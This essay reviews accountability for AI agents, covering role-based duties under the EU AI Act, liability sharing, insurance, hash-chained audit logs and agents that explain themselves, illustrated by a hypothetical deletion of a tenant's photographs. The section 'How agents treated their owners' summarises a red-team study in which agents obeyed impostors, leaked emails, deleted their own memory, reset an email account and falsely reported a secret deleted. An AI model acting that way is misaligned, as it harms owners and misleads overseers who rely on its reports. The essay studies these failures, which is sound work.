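Liability law mostly applies after harm has occurred, whereas role-based duties set out what each party must do beforehand. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Regulators can enforce these duties by requesting technical documentation and logs and by imposing fines.

Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI divides responsibilities among the parties involved. It is voluntary and sets no penalty for organisations that ignore it.

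A company can also divide duties among internal roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a code for providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the code, each provider should allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information.

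That last requirement makes it less likely that they will become moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over. OpenAI's decision to let its test run continue in June also shows why a company should settle in advance who is accountable for a risk.

In Marta's case, deleting old files is probably not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so most of the Act's heavier duties would not apply. Even if they did, each of the three firms would be the deployer of only its own agent, and none would be the deployer of the whole chain. Each firm could keep perfect records of its own step, but nobody would have to check that the agency's original instruction was still intact after the handovers.

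Jenkins and colleagues object that existing law assigns duties to roles, contexts or sectors that do not fully match an agent's whole workflow. Separate EU laws impose duties on whoever controls personal data, runs a platform or makes a medical device, so one workflow can fall under several incomplete sets of rules.

The objection is right about the current roles, but it doesn't show that roles can't work. Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to model who controls each decision in a workflow and when the duties to monitor, intervene, compensate or repair should pass to someone else. For example, a law could require any firm that delegates a deletion to pass on the original instruction and check a list of the affected files first. The letting agency would then have a clear duty, whatever the other firms called themselves.

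Some of the duties that the EU's AI Act assigns by role are already in force. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents, which may become an early test of those duties. But recent amendments have delayed a core part of the Act, so there is still little evidence of how well its roles fit agents.

### Shared liability, insurance and overlapping bodies

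If three firms contributed to Marta's loss, a court can divide liability among them. Suppose recovering the photographs costs €900, and the court assigns 50 per cent of the liability to the clean-up firm, 30 per cent to the records firm and 20 per cent to the letting agency. If the clean-up firm then went bankrupt and each firm owed only its own share, Marta would collect €450. Under joint and several liability, she could claim the full €900 from either remaining firm, which would then have to pursue the other for its share.

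The letting agency chose its contractor and Marta did not, so it makes more sense for the agency to bear the risk of the contractor's bankruptcy, even if paying €900 may seem harsh when it was only 20 per cent at fault. The rule also gives the agency a reason to check who else is in the chain. But it might lead large firms to refuse to work with small suppliers.

The EU Directive applies this rule to manufacturers who are liable for the same damage. According to the European Parliament's summary, these manufacturers include the makers of defective components, so Marta might also have a claim against the company that supplied the clean-up agent's model. She would need to show that the model itself was defective.

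Joint and several liability can spread a debt only among firms that are already liable. If a court finds that all three firms were reasonably careful and that no product was defective, Marta still gets nothing.

Compulsory insurance could help if it were combined with liability that does not depend on fault. The European Parliament recommended this combination for operators of high-risk AI systems in 2020, but it did not become law. Car insurance is a natural model. EU countries also have bodies that compensate people hit by unidentified vehicles, and a similar fund could pay people harmed by an AI agent that nobody can trace.

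Insurance alone gives a firm little reason to explain itself, as with Nadia's payment. An insurer can demand an explanation before it renews a policy and charge more if the answer is poor, which would make it a forum in Bovens's sense. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, which barely exist for agents, so early premiums would be largely guesswork.

The most elaborate plan for sharing responsibility is by Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. He objects that an agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result itself. His design gives these jobs to three separate branches:

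1. One branch writes the rules for a task into smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter).
2. Agents do the work inside protected hardware, within those rules.
3. An independent branch checks the work before any irreversible action, and refers disputes to a body whose members vote through the blockchain.

Agents that break the rules can lose money they have deposited. In Marta's case, the third branch could stop the deletion if it noticed that the instruction had become broader. This check is the design's best feature because it would help her more than compensation after the deletion.

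The system would work only if all three firms joined it, and Marta, as an outsider, would have no obvious standing before the voting body. Ruan's foundation also has its own digital token, so it has an interest in the result. Ruan illustrates the design with an imagined international payment and concedes that the legitimacy of the voting body needs more work. With more than sixty specialised institutions, the system might also recreate the problem of many hands at considerable expense.

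### Records, and the privacy they cost

Every proposal so far depends on someone being able to show what happened. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) suggest that for each task an agent should record the relevant circumstances at each decision, the options it considered, the one it chose and why, and the observed result. They accept that nobody can say in general how much detail is enough.

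A more detailed log poses a greater risk to privacy. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a medical agent, which must be open to audit because its mistakes could be catastrophic, but whose audit trail may contain intimate facts about patients. Similarly, someone else may use a home-security agent's records for surveillance. In Marta's case, the most complete evidence of her loss would be copies of her photographs, which the clean-up firm had no legitimate reason to keep.

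The technical answers that Jenkins and colleagues list include layered audit trails, restricted access to incident records, selective disclosure and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. A log of Marta's case could have three layers:

| Layer | What it holds | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | The time, the agents, the tool, the permission and the number of files | The firms involved, and Marta on request |
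| Instructions | The text that each agent received and passed on | An investigator, after a complaint |
| Files | A code for each deleted file, but not the file itself | Marta, and a court if necessary |

Investigators also need to know that nobody has changed the log. One standard method links the entries. If *e*ᵢ is the next entry, the software calculates

*c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text does. Altering one entry changes every later code. A firm could still rewrite the whole log and recalculate all the codes, so it should regularly send the latest one to an outsider.

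This method can also protect privacy. The entry can contain a code for a sensitive document stored elsewhere, so the firm can later delete the document without breaking the chain. But a code alone doesn't hide information that is easy to guess. For example, a computer can quickly try all one billion possible nine-digit social security numbers. To prevent this, the firm can add a long random value to the information before calculating the code, and store that value separately.

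In Marta's case, the conflict with privacy is fairly small. An investigator could read the three instructions side by side and see where "documents" became "folders" without looking at any photographs. The conflict is much greater when the agent's decision depends on the content, for example if it had judged each file by reading it. In that case, layers only limit who sees the private material.

The log would also have to work across three companies with different systems and different reasons to cooperate. A delegation token could show who passed authority to whom, but not how the wording changed. Firms already keep ordinary logs and link their entries with hashes, but Jenkins and colleagues still describe privacy-preserving records for agents as a research opportunity.

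Tallam treats recovery as a separate requirement, alongside traceability, auditability and controllability. Even a perfect log can't restore Marta's photographs, so she would probably prefer a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for two weeks to the best audit trail.

### How agents treated their owners

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) provides the strongest evidence about whether agents behave as if they are accountable to anyone. The researchers used OpenClaw to set up six agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account, access to Discord chat and an unrestricted command line, and could rewrite its own instructions.

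For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which an expected failure did not happen. Several of the failures involved agents obeying the wrong person:

- Agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him.
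- An agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but disclosed the number when the same person asked for the whole email.
- A researcher changed his display name to the owner's. The agent noticed in the existing channel, where it could see that his user ID had not changed. In a new private channel it believed him, and deleted the files that held its memory and settings.
- Two agents that a non-owner had told to reply to each other kept going for at least nine days.

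In the case closest to Marta's, a researcher gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, and she approved twice. The reset destroyed the local email setup, which the owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

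Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents do not reliably behave as if they are accountable to their owners. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. This seems a fair reading, although in one case an agent named Ash did follow its owner. Ash had spent over an hour promising an angry researcher that it would leave the Discord server. When its owner told it that the server was Ash's own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, Ash immediately agreed to stay.

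Ash obeyed its owner when he stepped in but protected his interests poorly when he was absent. This is a serious weakness because people delegate work so that they don't have to be there.

The agents also resisted some attacks. They refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored emails directly, and they rejected more than 14 versions of a message with fake administrator commands. The study shows that the failures can happen, but the researchers say they did not aim to estimate how often. The agents had unusually wide powers, the software was buggy, and developers have since released stronger models, so it would be a mistake to apply the results directly to a tightly managed agent today.

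Shapira and colleagues ask whether the person who requested the reset, the agent, its owner, the developers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model was at fault, but leave the question open. California's law would at least rule out the agent.

### Agents that explain themselves

Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in accountability as well as being subject to it. An agent could give an account of its conduct and demand one from another agent. The process has three phases (information, debate and judgement), which correspond to the parts of Bovens's definition. The judgement can lead to a sanction, a correction, compensation or a change that stops the problem from happening again.

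They illustrate this with an invented earthquake. A supply robot arrives hours late, and its human operator asks why. The robot explains that it gave way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle that was not on its map. It hadn't asked for a new map because its rules allowed that only if the old one was at least a day out of date. The operator shortens the limit to an hour and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so they can fly more often. A few days later, several drones break down for lack of maintenance, and the operator has to give an account to a supervisor.

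The example shows a drawback of the idea, since one of the remedies causes the next failure. It also supports the idea, because the robot's answers alerted the operator to a bad rule that a log of its movements might not have revealed. Agents could also make questioning cheap enough to use for small losses, which rarely justify a lawsuit.

In Marta's case, the letting agency's agent could ask the records firm's agent why it had emptied a folder, and that agent could ask the next one. The agency might know within seconds where the instruction had changed. It could then require its contractors' agents to quote the original instruction at every handover.

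DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry suggests the objection that an account is worth little if the actor giving it bears no consequences. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. That may hold for software designed to maximise a score that includes the sanction, but it is much less certain for an agent based on a language model.

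This objection is decisive if the account is meant to deter the agent, but not if it is meant to help people find a fault. The robot's explanation had to be accurate to be useful, but the robot didn't have to fear anything. Ash's false report of a deletion shows that an agent's account can be badly wrong. A false account may be worse than none, because people and other agents will act on it. An agent's explanation should therefore count only as a lead until somebody checks it against records the agent could not edit.

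Jenkins and colleagues suggest that agents could also ask other agents for criticism. The evidence from Shapira and colleagues is mixed. One agent warned another that a researcher was using the same trick on both of them, and the second agent became more careful. In another case, two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account. They checked by asking that same account, accepted its answer and congratulated each other on their caution. Their conclusion happened to be correct, but agents that share a flaw in their reasoning will not find it by consulting each other.

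Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda, and nobody has tested the full process on working agents. They also assume that whoever asks for an account has a right to one. The letting agency could obtain that right by contract, but Marta has no contract with anyone in the chain, so she could question the agents only if a law or a court gave her that right.
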